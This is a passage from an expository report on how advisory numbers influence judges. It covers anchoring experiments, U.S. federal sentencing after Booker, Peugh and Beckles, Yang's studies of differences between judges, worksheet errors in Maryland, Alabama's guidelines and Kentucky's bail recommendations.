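Without the article, the median award was $500,000 after the low number, $750,000 after no number and $1 million after the high one. With the article, the medians were $750,000, $1 million and $1 million. The low number still lowered the median by $250,000. The article also raised the median by $250,000 after the low number and after no number, and may have given the judges new anchors. It closed the gap between the high number and no number, but that benefit is doubtful because a different statistical test found no clear effect of the high number in the first place.

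Asking judges to explain their awards did not reduce anchoring in an earlier experiment by the same researchers. Bystranowski and colleagues list that experiment among the encouraging evidence for making people accountable, but the researchers who ran it describe the attempt as a failure. A second number from the opposing side was associated with a smaller anchoring effect in comparisons with people who saw no anchor, but not in comparisons of high and low anchors. In German courts, the second number may not be independent of the first, because Englich found that defense lawyers moved their recommendations toward the prosecutor's demand.

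Judges could also settle on a tentative sentence before they see the official number. Bennett, a federal trial judge who blames anchoring for keeping federal sentences close to the guidelines, proposes moving the guideline range to the end of the report that judges receive before sentencing. A judge would first write down a preliminary range, then have to explain any difference between it and the guideline range. This would at least leave a record of how far the official number moved the judge. It might not prevent the judge from being moved, however. In the pension experiment, most of the South Korean employees revised their choices after seeing the advice.

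### From dice to official ranges

These experiments provide convincing evidence of causation because judges were randomly assigned the numbers they saw. Causation is harder to establish from court records, since prosecutors ask for longer sentences in worse cases.

But the judges in these experiments were not deciding real cases. They read about a page of facts, heard no witnesses, consulted no colleagues and faced no appeal. Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that the Canadian judges may have been less motivated than in a real case and more inclined to look for a simple cue. Real courtrooms also contain many competing numbers, while most experiments supply one or two. Diamond and colleagues studied recordings of actual jury deliberations and concluded that fears about the influence of lawyers' damage requests were overstated. Mistakes in real sentencing paperwork, like those researchers found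 in Maryland, offer a more realistic test with judges.

Unlike a dice roll, an official range gives a judge information about the case, and departing from it may have consequences for the judge. The dice experiment therefore can't show how much of a range's influence is due to anchoring.

In the pooled results, the average effect compared with seeing no number was 0.52 for irrelevant anchors and 0.59 for relevant ones, such as awards in similar cases. The small difference is a rough clue that people don't follow numbers mainly for their information, since relevance should then matter more. But these averages come from different experiments, and only two results in the comparisons of high and low numbers involved relevant anchors, so the question remains open.

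Anchoring does not by itself make an official range a bad idea. If judges' sentences depend partly on whichever number they heard last, a sensible range would at least pull those sentences in the same direction. Rachlinski and colleagues conclude that the only reliable cure may be to restrict judges' discretion with fairly tight guidelines, though they concede that judges might then feel like calculating machines.

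## Federal sentencing before and after Booker

Congress required federal judges to follow tight sentencing guidelines for almost two decades. Since January 2005, judges have still calculated ranges from the same grid but have been free to sentence outside them. The federal courts therefore have a long record of what professionals do when a binding number becomes advisory.

### From open discretion to binding ranges

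Before 1984 a federal judge could impose any sentence between the minimum and maximum that Congress had set for the crime, and appeals courts had almost no power to review the choice. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge who campaigned for reform, called judges' sentencing powers "terrifying and intolerable". *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2013) describes a 1970s study in which federal judges read identical reports on a defendant, and one chose three years in prison while another chose twenty.

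The Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 abolished federal parole and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission to write guidelines that would bind judges. The Commission began by examining 10,000 reports on past cases to see how judges had been sentencing, then adjusted the results to make them more consistent and to follow instructions from Congress. Its guidelines applied to crimes committed after November 1, 1987. The sentencing ranges were narrow, with the top no more than six months or 25% above the bottom, whichever was greater.

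A judge could sentence outside the range only if the case involved a circumstance that the Commission had not adequately considered. The Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World* calls this an extremely high burden in practice. The guidelines were therefore presumptive, as this report uses the term.

Judges' sentences became somewhat more alike under the guidelines. Yang cites research by Anderson, Kling and Stith in 25 cities, which found that the expected difference between two judges' sentences fell from 17%, or 4.9 months, in 1986–87 to 11%, or 3.9 months, in 1988–93. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the identity of the judge accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences before the guidelines and 1.24% a decade later. Both percentages are small because most of the variation comes from differences between crimes and defendants.

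In 1996 the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to trial judges who departed from the range. Congress reversed this in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which made appeal courts decide afresh whether a departure was justified. According to *Racial disparity in the wake of the Booker/Fanfan decision* (Ulmer and colleagues, 2011), Congress also directed the Commission to reduce the ways judges could depart. In Yang's figures, below-range sentences were less common under these rules than at any other time between 2000 and 2009.

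### How the ranges became advisory

Under the binding guidelines, judges often found further facts after the verdict, such as a larger quantity of drugs, and these could raise the longest sentence the judge was allowed to impose. On January 12, 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial, and the ruling ended the binding system.

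The Court struck out the provisions that made the ranges binding, rather than keeping them binding and making juries find the facts. Judges went on finding the same kinds of facts and calculating ranges from them, but the top of the range no longer limited the sentence. The Court told judges to "consult" the guidelines and take them into account. *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker* (Bissonnette, 2006) points out that the Court did not explain what consulting meant.

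In three 2007 cases, *Rita*, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, the Supreme Court settled much of how judges should use the guidelines now that they were advisory. Suppose the guideline range is 57 to 71 months and the judge thinks 40 months is enough. Under *Gall*, the judge must still begin by calculating the range correctly, and an appeals court can reverse the sentence if the judge miscalculates it.

Defendants who did not object to a miscalculated guidelines range at sentencing normally have to show a reasonable probability that the error changed their sentence. In *Molina-Martinez* (2016), the Supreme Court ruled that the use of the wrong range is usually enough to show this. The Court assumed that judges who start from different ranges tend to give different sentences.

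After calculating the range, the judge hears both sides and weighs the other factors in the sentencing statute. The judge may not presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. Judges may also reject a range because they disagree with the Commission's policy, even if nothing about the defendant is unusual. The Supreme Court held this in *Kimbrough*, a case about the much heavier penalties for crack than for powder cocaine.

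The judge may therefore choose 40 months, but *Gall* requires a stronger justification for a large deviation than for a small one. A sentence of 40 months is 17 months below the range, so it needs more explanation than a sentence of 55 months, which is 2 months below.

If either side appeals, *Rita* allows but does not require the appeals court to presume that a sentence of 57 months, which is within the range, is reasonable. The court may not presume that 40 months is unreasonable because it is below the range. It must give the judge's decision considerable deference, but it can consider how far the sentence is from the range. Yang calls the range a "safe harbor" from appellate scrutiny.

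These rules discourage judges from departing from the guidelines, though probably only modestly. Yang calculates that appeal courts reversed or sent back 36% of the appeals that raised *Booker* sentencing issues in 2006 and 26% in 2008, after *Gall*. Most sentences never reach an appeal court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* covers 66,662 sentences and 6,159 appeals decided in the same year, and those appeals include disputes about later changes to a sentence. A judge who wants to impose 40 months is more certain to have to give the extra explanation than to be reversed.

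### Marvin Peugh's two ranges

The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which include laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. In 2013 the Supreme Court had to decide whether a change in an advisory range could violate that ban.

Marvin Peugh and his cousin ran two farming businesses in Illinois. In 1999 and 2000 they obtained bank loans by inventing contracts for future grain deliveries, and they wrote bad checks between their accounts to inflate the balances. A jury convicted Peugh of five counts of bank fraud. By the time he was sentenced in 2010, the Commission had made the fraud guidelines much harsher. A loss of more than $2.5 million, for example, added 18 offense levels instead of 13.

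The manual in force when Peugh committed his crimes gave a range of 30 to 37 months, and the 2009 manual gave 70 to 87. The judge used the newer manual, refused to go below its range and sentenced him to 70 months. Congress had not changed the statutory sentencing limits for his crimes, so the government argued that only the advice had changed.

In *Peugh v. United States* (2013), five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Peugh. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the majority, asked whether the new range created a significant risk of a higher sentence. She relied on a 1987 case about Florida's guidelines, which judges could depart from only by giving "clear and convincing" written reasons that an appeals court could review. The federal procedures were less strict, but she saw the difference as one of degree, because they also made a sentence outside the range less likely.

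The government compared the guidelines to a policy paper that a judge might find persuasive. Sotomayor replied that judges don't risk reversal for failing to consult a policy paper, and don't have to justify how far they depart from one. She also cited the Commission's data showing that, since 2007, judges had gone outside the range without a government motion in less than a fifth of cases, and that sentences had tended to rise and fall with the ranges. A higher range could also affect a case before sentencing by putting more pressure on the defendant to plead guilty.

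The government also argued that if the ranges were binding enough to violate the ban on retroactive punishment, they must also violate the jury right, and the solution in *Booker* would fail. Sotomayor answered that the two rights require different tests. The jury right concerns the sentences a defendant is legally eligible for, while the ban on retroactive punishment concerns the sentence a defendant is likely to get. An advisory range can raise the likely sentence without changing the legal maximum.

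### The dissent and *Beckles*

Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling, agreed that the guidelines influence judges and may "nudge" them toward the range, but he attributed this to "persuasive force". The Commission has national data and expert staff, while a single judge has limited experience. Thomas argued that if a new range leads a judge to impose a higher sentence, the defendant has only run the risk of "a more accurate sentence".

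Thomas did not think the procedures constrained judges either. In his view, judges have to calculate the range correctly because they can't properly consider the advice if they have it wrong. He also thought an appeals court was unlikely to reverse a sentence that fell within either the old range or the new one. He pointed out that even after the ruling, a judge could calculate Peugh's range under the old manual, read the new one and choose 70 months because of it.

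The majority conceded this last point, but the ruling changed which sentences a judge had to justify. Under a range of 70 to 87 months, the judge could impose 70 and receive the benefit of the doubt on appeal. Under a range of 30 to 37, the same 70 months would be a large upward deviation that the judge would have to justify.

The dispute is partly about why judges follow the range. Thomas thought they learn from it, while Sotomayor emphasized the burden of deviating. The 70-month sentence doesn't show which explanation is right, because the trial judge called a sentence within the range "the most appropriate" for Peugh after starting from the higher range. Thomas's own account of the fraud amendments also gives reason to doubt that a newer range is always more accurate. It includes an instruction from Congress to reconsider the ranges after Congress raised the maximum penalties for other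 kinds of fraud.

Thomas's view prevailed four years later in *Beckles v. United States*. Travis Beckles argued that part of the guidelines was unconstitutionally vague, meaning too unclear for people to know what it covers or for judges to apply it consistently. According to SCOTUSblog, the government agreed that defendants could challenge guidelines on this ground, so the Court appointed an outside lawyer to argue that they couldn't. Five justices joined a broad ruling that defendants could not bring such challenges.

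The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned in *Beckles* that advisory guidelines guide a judge's discretion without constraining it. Before there were guidelines, Congress had long allowed judges wide discretion over sentences. If that was constitutional, the Court concluded, then giving judges the same discretion along with imprecise advice was constitutional too.

The two rulings can coexist because *Peugh* is about the sentence a defendant is likely to receive, while *Beckles* is about the sentences a judge is permitted to impose. But defendants will find this distinction hard to appreciate, because someone with a longer sentence due to a vague guideline has suffered much the same practical harm as Peugh and has no similar remedy. Courts draw comparable distinctions when they ask whether a government agency's guidance is really a rule.

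### How often judges stay within the range

In the Commission's older annual figures, the share of sentences within the guideline range fell from about 72% in fiscal year 2004, before *Booker* and under the tightened rules, to about 62% in 2006 and about 55% in 2011. Yang also found that below-range sentences jumped just after *Booker* and kept rising through 2009.

Comparisons with later years need care because the Commission changed its methods starting with the fiscal 2018 data. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quarterly Data Report* for fiscal 2025 explains that the Commission now groups departures with sentences inside the range and counts variances separately. It also classifies crimes by the guideline the judge applied instead of the statutory maximum, and counts any sentence over 470 months as 470. The combined 68.8% for fiscal 2025 therefore shouldn't be compared with the old within-range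 rates; the 51.5% of sentences inside the range is a closer match.

| Sentence in fiscal 2025 | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Within the range | 51.5% |
| Below, by variance without a government motion | 17.2% |
| Below, by variance on a government motion | 9.6% |
| Below, by departure for helping prosecutors | 8.2% |
| Below, by departure under an early-disposition program | 6.1% |
| Below, by other departure | 2.7% |
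| Above the range, by departure or variance | 4.8% |

Prosecutors often supported sentences outside the range. Of the 32,057 such sentences, 16,636, or just over half, were reductions that prosecutors had proposed, requested or agreed to. Judges granted 5,546 downward variances on defense motions that the government opposed. Those variances made up 8.4% of all sentences, far less than the 48.5% that fell outside the range.

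Judges may be about as willing to go below the range on their own as they were in 2011. Bennett cites a Commission figure of 18.6% for below-range sentences without government sponsorship in fiscal 2011. The equivalent share in 2025, counting both variances and departures, was also 18.6%. Above-range sentences rose from 1.9% to 4.8%. A change in methods makes the comparison inexact, but the figures give no sign of a steady drift toward leniency.

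Immigration cases, in which judges usually stay within the range, made up 38% of the 2025 total. Judges stayed within the range in only 40.3% of all other cases.

Another rule change will affect the fiscal 2026 figures. On November 1, 2025, an amendment to the guidelines manual removed most departures, though judges can still give the same sentences as variances. In fiscal 2025, judges made 2,045 departures for reasons other than help to prosecutors or early disposition. If these had been counted as variances, the variance rate would have been 34.3% instead of 31.2%, with no change in any sentence. A rise of about that size in fiscal 2026 would therefore not be evidence that judges had become more independent.

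### What the within-range rate leaves out

The 51.5% rate understates the influence of the ranges because it leaves out judges who move only part of the way toward them. A judge who would have chosen 40 months without seeing a range, but settles on 50 after seeing one of 57 to 71, counts as deviating.

Sotomayor quoted an earlier opinion to argue that if a judge uses the range as the starting point for explaining a deviation from it, the guidelines are "in a real sense the basis for the sentence". The range also matters in many of the government-supported reductions, since a prosecutor who offers a defendant two years below the bottom of the range is bargaining from a number in the guidelines table.

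Agreement between sentences and the guideline ranges can also exaggerate the ranges' influence. The Commission built the ranges partly from judges' past sentences, so a judge with ordinary views would often have chosen a sentence within the range without guidelines. Some ranges are easy to match. The median immigration sentence in fiscal 2025 was five months, and when a range runs from zero to six months, almost any short sentence falls within it. In other cases the defense and prosecution have already agreed on a sentence within the range, and the judge accepts it.

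A better test is whether sentences change when a range does. In the Commission data that Sotomayor cited, sentences moved with the ranges, which is hard to explain if judges ignore them. However, the Commission usually raises a range when people have come to see a crime as more serious, and judges may share that opinion. Prosecutors may also change their plea offers. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers need cases where the range changed and little else did.

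### Stable averages and growing differences

Judges had complained for years that the guidelines were too harsh. Yet when *Booker* gave them the freedom to deviate, the length of most defendants' sentences did not change significantly, according to Bennett, the trial judge who proposed moving the range to the end of the report that judges receive. He thinks anchoring is the main reason, because judges calculate the range so early in the process.

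The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers likewise reported no significant change in average sentences for most offenses. Other accounts report changes in opposite directions. Yang's graphs show average sentences holding steady for five years before *Booker* and then beginning to fall, especially where prosecutors had not charged a crime with a mandatory minimum. *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History of Federal Sentencing Law and Policy*, a review written twenty years after the ruling, reports that the average federal sentence has increased.

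Differences in time period and case mix could account for much of this disagreement. The average sentence in fiscal 2025 was 47 months, with an average of 10 months in immigration cases and about 69 in all others. If immigration's share of cases rose from 38% to 50%, the overall average would drop to about 40 months even if no judge became more lenient.

Yang avoided part of this problem by comparing judges in the same courthouse. Most federal courts assign cases at random, so over time each judge should receive a similar mix. If one judge's sentences are consistently longer than a colleague's, the cases are unlikely to be the reason. The published version of the study, Yang (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and reports that differences in sentencing between judges doubled after the guidelines became advisory.

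Yang's 2013 draft, which used a smaller sample of 270,334 cases, describes the method. Yang first checked whether judges in each courthouse had defendants of similar age, sex, race, education and family size, and dropped courthouses where they didn't. Yang then measured the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation from the courthouse average, meaning one harsher or more lenient than about five in six colleagues.

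| Period | Extra months from a harsher judge, all cases | Extra months, no mandatory minimum charged | Added chance of a below-range sentence from a more lenient judge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 to April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 to January 2005, tightened rules | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 to November 2007, after *Booker* | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 to September 2009, after *Gall* and *Kimbrough* | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

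*Excluding reductions for helping prosecutors. Points are percentage points.

Bennett and Yang can both be right. Suppose two judges each impose 60 months for the same crime under binding guidelines. Once the range becomes advisory, one imposes 55 months and the other 65. The average is still 60, but the judges now differ by ten months, so a defendant's sentence depends on which of them gets the case.

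The figures also suggest that most judges stayed fairly close to their colleagues. A difference of 5.3 months matters to a prisoner, but it is small compared with the gap between three years and twenty years in the study from the 1970s. In that study, judges responded to written reports, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

Neither author has established the cause as firmly as the headline results suggest. About half of the rise in Yang's first column came before *Booker*, while the guidelines were still binding. In cases without a mandatory minimum charge, differences in sentence length were almost the same under the tightened rules as after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Those estimates are uncertain, but they make it hard to attribute the whole doubling to the guidelines becoming advisory.

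The last column fits the legal history better. Judges' willingness to go below the range varied less when Congress tightened the rules and more when the Supreme Court relaxed them. This is good evidence that legal obstacles to deviating had been restraining some judges.

Prosecutors also contribute to the differences between judges. Excluding cases with mandatory minimums substantially reduces most of the estimated differences in sentence length, and Yang concludes that prosecutors apply these minimums selectively, depending on which judge has the case. They can do so by adding charges after the case is assigned to a judge. Some of the apparent disagreement between judges may therefore come from how prosecutors respond to them.

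Anchoring, Bennett's explanation, would produce a stable average, but judges might also have stayed near the ranges because they found most of them acceptable. In a 2010 Commission survey that Yang cites, 75% of federal trial judges said the advisory system best achieved the purposes of sentencing, and only 3% preferred the old mandatory one. Many judges may have wanted the freedom to handle unusual cases without wanting different sentences for ordinary ones. Having to give extra explanation for deviations could also have kept judges near the ranges.

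Later studies also found large differences between some judges. Law360 reports that the U.S. Sentencing Commission compared judges within 30 major cities and concluded that in most of them, sentences increasingly depended on which judge had the case. In Oklahoma City, however, the differences shrank.

TRAC, a research center that collects government records, covers 873 judges and 301,326 defendants from 2016 to 2020 in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*. In seven of the 159 courthouses it compared, every judge had the same median sentence, and in another 30 the medians were within six months. In five courthouses, the medians differed by more than 60 months. Judges in all 159 had to start from the same guidelines manual, so the duty to calculate a range leaves room for wide disagreement.

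In Yang's draft, being sentenced in a district one standard deviation harsher also added 7.8 months in the first period and 11.3 in the last. These figures are less reliable than the comparisons within courthouses because cases aren't assigned to districts at random, and a fraud case in New York may be quite unlike one in North Dakota.

### Judges who never worked under binding guidelines

Some of the judges in Yang's sample took office after *Booker* and had never had to follow the ranges. They were 4.6 percentage points more likely than colleagues in the same courthouse to go below the range without a motion from prosecutors rewarding the defendant's help, and 2.4 points more likely to go above it. Since they deviated more in both directions, they don't seem to have been simply more lenient. Their average sentences did not differ clearly from those of other judges.

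Yang suggests that the new judges were less anchored to the guidelines. That may be true in a loose sense, but it isn't quite the anchoring that psychologists test in experiments, where a number seen first influences later judgments. New and experienced judges calculate the same range at the same stage, so it should influence both. The difference suggests that experienced judges had also developed a habit or a professional norm during the years when following the range was compulsory. If so, advice that used to be a rule may be more binding than advice that never was, at least until the judges who worked under the rule retire.

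The pattern could have other explanations. New judges might differ in age or outlook, although Yang found that the pattern wasn't just a result of which president had appointed them. The data end in 2009, when the post-*Booker* judges had at most a few years of experience. If habit is the reason, some of the increase in differences between judges could be temporary, because eventually every judge will have learned the job under advisory guidelines.

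### The dispute over racial disparity

Several Commission reports found that the gap in sentence length between Black and White men had grown since *Booker*. William Pryor, then the Commission's acting chair, cited growing disparities when he called for a new mandatory system. Advocates for sentencing reform replied in Justice Roundtable's *USSC Report on Racial Disparity Is Flawed and Being Misused* (2018) that the gap between White and Black defendants had narrowed significantly.

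Both claims could be correct if they refer to different gaps. Suppose Congress cuts the penalties for a drug crime for which most defendants are Black. The gap between the average Black and White sentence may fall from 40 months to 25, while the gap among defendants with similar crimes and records rises from two months to four. The first gap measures the overall difference in punishment between the groups, and the second is closer to a test of whether judges treat similar people differently.

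Studies of similar cases have also produced different results. *Free at Last?* (Yang 2015) found that the sentencing gap between comparable Black and White defendants grew by about two months after *Booker*, or 4% of the average sentence. The increase was larger among judges appointed after the ruling, and prosecutors also became more likely to charge Black defendants with crimes that carried binding mandatory minimums. Ulmer and colleagues reexamined the question and found no significant change in racial disparities in sentence length. Baron-Evans and Stith (2012), who defend the advisory system, argue that different methods give different results and that the Commission failed to report fluctuations that would have undermined its conclusion.

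Measuring racial disparity is difficult partly because researchers must decide what to hold constant. They often compare defendants with the same offense level and criminal history, and therefore the same guideline range. This can show whether judges treat those defendants unequally, but not whether the ranges themselves are fair. If the guidelines assign too high a level to crimes for which more Black defendants are convicted, judges who follow every range will pass that unfairness on, and the comparison will show no disparity.

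## Cases where only the advice changed

To isolate the effect of advice, researchers look for natural experiments, events outside their control that change the advice but leave the cases much as they were. In Maryland, clerical mistakes changed the advice and little else. In Alabama, Kentucky and the U.S. immigration service, officials changed the advice deliberately and usually changed something else at the same time.

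### Wrong ranges on Maryland worksheets

Maryland's sentencing guidelines have always been voluntary. *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2011) reports that judges there did not have to explain a sentence outside the guideline range, and that no court examined their reasons. Fewer than half of sentences fell within the range.

Before sentencing, a prosecutor, probation agent or defense lawyer worked out the range on a paper worksheet. They looked up the seriousness of the crime, added points for the defendant's record, found the matching box in one of three grids and copied its range. Violent crimes needed an extra step to score the details of the offense, and their grid had 120 boxes. The judge wrote the sentence on the finished worksheet and signed it.

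Bushway and colleagues recalculated the range for 17,052 sentences from 2001 to 2004, all of men aged 18 to 35 convicted on a single count. They checked apparent mistakes against the original worksheets to exclude typing errors made later in the state's database. In 1,714 cases, or 10%, the judge had received the wrong range. Somebody had copied the wrong range from the grid in 1,588 cases, looked up the wrong seriousness score in 100, and added up the points incorrectly in only 26.

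Lawyers seem to have caught few of these errors. One Baltimore public defender recalled noticing about one bad worksheet a year, and said the defense's copy, the last of six made with contact paper, was often hard to read.

Some mistakes were large. Measured at the midpoint of the range, the correct recommendation averaged 45 months. Recommendations that were too low were off by an average of 17.6 months, and those that were too high by 27.4. The median errors were smaller, at 10.7 and 12 months.

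### How far the mistakes moved sentences

Bushway and colleagues split each recommendation into the correct number of months, *A*, any months wrongly added, *H*, and any wrongly left out, *L*. They then estimated how the sentence varied with each part:

sentence = *a* × *A* + *h* × *H* − *l* × *L* + other factors

The other factors include the defendant's age and race, the court, and whether there was a plea bargain. If judges ignored the worksheet, or somebody corrected it in time, *h* and *l* should be zero. If judges relied on the worksheet and never noticed a mistake, *h* and *l* should equal *a*.

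| Type of crime | Days added per month correctly recommended (*a*) | Days added per month wrongly included (*h*) | Days removed per month wrongly left out (*l*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 11.8 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Violent | 21.5 | 12.6 | 21.7 |
| Property | 13.0 | 0.5 (not clearly different from zero) | 2.1 (not clearly different from zero) |

In drug cases, a month added to the recommended sentence by mistake changed the actual sentence about half as much as a month that belonged there. The rest of the link between recommendations and sentences presumably reflects agreement between judges and the people who wrote the guidelines about which crimes are worse. Anyone who judged the guidelines' influence only by how closely sentences tracked them would have estimated it at about twice its actual size.

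Bushway and colleagues say in summary that a typical error that was 18 months too low cut the sentence by nearly 8 months, while one that was 27 months too high added 4. Those figures are hard to reproduce from the estimates in the table. Multiplying each estimate by the average error for that type of crime, and weighting by the number of errors, gives a change of between 5 and 6 months in either direction. The direction of the error made a clear difference only in violent cases, and that difference disappeared among defendants who had pleaded guilty.

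The mistakes had no detectable effect on sentences for property crimes. Bushway and colleagues suggest that judges already knew what such crimes deserved, because many had dealt with large numbers of them in lower courts. The evidence for the lack of an effect is good for ranges that were too high, since the estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one in drug cases. It is much weaker for ranges that were too low, because there were only 167 of them and the data can't rule out that judges followed them as closely as correct ranges. The researchers also tested directly whether wrong ranges had less effect on sentences for crimes that a court saw more often, and the results were mixed.

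Plea bargaining is the main threat to the study. Prosecutors and defense lawyers negotiate over these worksheets, so they might agree on a sentence and then write down a range to match. The "mistake" would then be a result of the sentence, not a cause of it. Bushway and colleagues found that drug cases with plea bargains were more likely to have a range that was too high, which fits this explanation. But if lawyers were choosing the range to fit a deal, sentences should have followed the wrong range closely, and in drug cases they followed it only halfway. Errors were also less common for crimes that a court handled often, as one would expect if they were honest mistakes that people learned to avoid with practice.

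Much of the effect had disappeared by the time prisoners were released. In drug cases, each month wrongly added to the recommendation led to about three more days served, so an extra 27 months on the worksheet meant roughly 12 more weeks in prison. The errors had no reliable effect on time served for violent and property crimes. Parole boards receive the worksheet too, but they also know how a prisoner has behaved since sentencing.

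### Alabama's guidelines, first voluntary and then presumptive

Alabama had no sentencing guidelines until October 2006, when it introduced voluntary ones for 26 felonies. Judges had to complete a worksheet that produced a recommended sentence, but they could depart from it without penalty, and neither side could generally appeal on the ground that a judge had departed. In 2013 the legislature made the guidelines presumptive for many nonviolent crimes, so a judge who wanted a different sentence for one of those crimes had to identify an aggravating or mitigating circumstance.

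Alabama's 2013 change gave the same guidelines more legal force, the reverse of *Booker*, which turned binding ranges into advice. It also differs from the Maryland case, where the numbers were wrong but their legal status never changed.

Edwards, Rushin and Colquitt (2019), in *The Effects of Voluntary and Presumptive Sentencing Guidelines*, studied 221,934 sentences that 355 judges imposed from 2002 to 2015. They compared crimes that the worksheets covered with crimes that they didn't, before and after each change. Sentences became about seven months shorter when the voluntary guidelines took effect, and fell by almost two years when the guidelines became presumptive.

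The voluntary guidelines had their clearest effect on judges whose sentences had been neither especially harsh nor especially lenient, while the presumptive guidelines had their clearest effect on the harshest judges. This is hard to explain if judges follow advice mainly because it tells them what their colleagues do. The harshest judges were furthest from the norm and had the most to learn from a recommended sentence, yet the clearest change in their behavior came only when the law made it harder to reject one. They probably knew they were harsher than other judges and meant to be. This inference needs some caution, because an effect can be statistically clearer in one group without being larger there.

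Edwards and colleagues also found that the racial gap in sentence length shrank by about eight to twelve months and that judges became more alike in their sentencing. This is consistent with Yang's finding that federal judges grew further apart after *Booker*.

The two headline figures don't show that a presumptive guideline is three times as powerful as a voluntary one. The 2013 change applied only to nonviolent crimes, while the 2006 guidelines also covered murder, rape and robbery. The data also extend at most a few years past 2013. Anything else that affected only the crimes on the worksheets, such as a change in how prosecutors charged them, would look like an effect of the guidelines. Edwards and colleagues are careful to say that the guidelines "coincided with" shorter sentences. When the study appeared, Colquitt chaired the Alabama Sentencing Commission, which produced the guidelines.

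Even the voluntary stage changed more than the advice, because judges now had to complete a worksheet. Scoring a defendant's record line by line may change how a judge sentences, whatever number the worksheet produces.

### A recommendation added to an existing score in Kentucky

Kentucky judges usually set bail over the phone. Within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, a pretrial officer, who works for the court, describes the person and the alleged crime to a judge, who decides in a few minutes whether to require money for release. In 2011 the officer also had a risk score from 0 to 24, based on twelve yes-or-no questions. Being charged while another case was pending added seven points, for example, and a previous felony conviction added one. The judge heard only a label, which was "low" risk for scores up to 5, "moderate" for 6 to 13 and "high" for 14 or more.

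On June 8, 2011, a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone with a low or moderate score. The method of calculating the score stayed the same. A judge could still require money by giving the officer a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

The new recommendation covered about 90% of defendants, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching what judges already did would have applied to scores below 4, not below 14. The legislature evidently wanted more people released, and nothing in the scores required it to set the cutoff at 14.

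Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Under the law, police were also to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offenses, so Albright left those offenses out. Release without money bail rose about 16 percentage points more among low- and moderate-risk defendants than among high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. That was an increase of about half from the low- and moderate-risk group's starting rate of 31%.

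The more careful estimate compares defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Before the law, those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, because they had a milder label and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap grew by 6.2 points to 12.7, a 40% increase on the 16% rate just above the line. This effect is smaller than the ten-point rise among defendants with scores of 13, which Albright measures against all high-risk defendants.

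The law also required judges to consider the risk label. Before, they could decide without hearing it. Some of the 6.2 points may therefore come from judges who were hearing the label for the first time.

Albright estimates how often judges used the label before the law from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap at that line was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 afterward. If the label affects every judge who hears it in the same way, judges must have been using it in 7.9/9.9, or about 80%, of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, which gives Albright's figure of 30–40%. The 80% is rough because Albright has less than three months of data from before the law, so the 7.9-point gap could easily have been somewhat larger or smaller.

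Another of Albright's tests avoids the problem almost entirely. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanor charge and had none of the risk factors on the list, so a judge would hardly need a label to see they were low risk. The share of this group released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. Judges had learned nothing new about these defendants, so better information about risk can't explain the change.

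### Why judges might welcome a recommendation

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature advised release. In the bail example used earlier, the judge releases anyone with a risk below 25%. If a recommendation to release shifts a third of the blame for misconduct onto the legislature, the judge's loss from misconduct falls from 3 to 2 and the cutoff rises to 33%. The judge then releases a defendant with an estimated risk of 30%, even though that estimate has not changed.

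The usual worry about advisory numbers is the extra penalty for a mistake made against advice, which is McLaughlin and Spiess's focus. Albright focuses instead on the smaller penalty for a mistake that follows the advice. The difference matters in Kentucky because a judge who wrongly required money bail from a harmless defendant was unlikely to be found out, with or without the recommendation.

The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Relief from blame should matter most in close cases, yet the increase was about as large among defendants with no risk factors as among the rest. Judges may also have taken the recommendation as what the legislature now expected of them, and complied out of respect. Or they may have followed the easier course, since they now had to give a reason for requiring money but not for releasing someone. Albright's model compares only two possibilities,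 that recommendations change judges' predictions and that they change the consequences judges face for mistakes, so ruling out the first doesn't prove the second. Albright's example of judges invoking this kind of cover comes from New York, where judges said they were releasing people because the law forced them to, so it involves an order rather than advice.

### Following and ignoring the same advice

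Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, told The Intercept (2020) that judges in the state often disregard the bail risk tool. According to the article, nobody oversees how judges use the scores, and there is no penalty for ignoring them.

This is compatible with Albright's results. An increase of 16 points from 31% brings release without money bail to about 47%, so judges were still rejecting the recommendation in more than half of the cases where it applied. Out of every 100 such decisions, 69 could have changed and about 16 did. Albright's percentage increases look large partly because the starting rate was low.

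The effect on the number of people in jail must also have been smaller than the effect on bail decisions, because some defendants can pay. Suppose half of those who have to post money do. When 31 defendants in 100 are released without money bail, about half of the other 69 pay, and roughly 65 get out in total. When 47 are released without it, about half of the other 53 pay, and the total is roughly 73. The judge's decision has changed for 16 people, but only 8 more have left jail. If judges mostly stop requiring money from people who could have afforded it, the increase in releases is smaller still. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), who use Kentucky and Virginia as case studies, likewise stress that the effects of risk tools depend on how judges use them.

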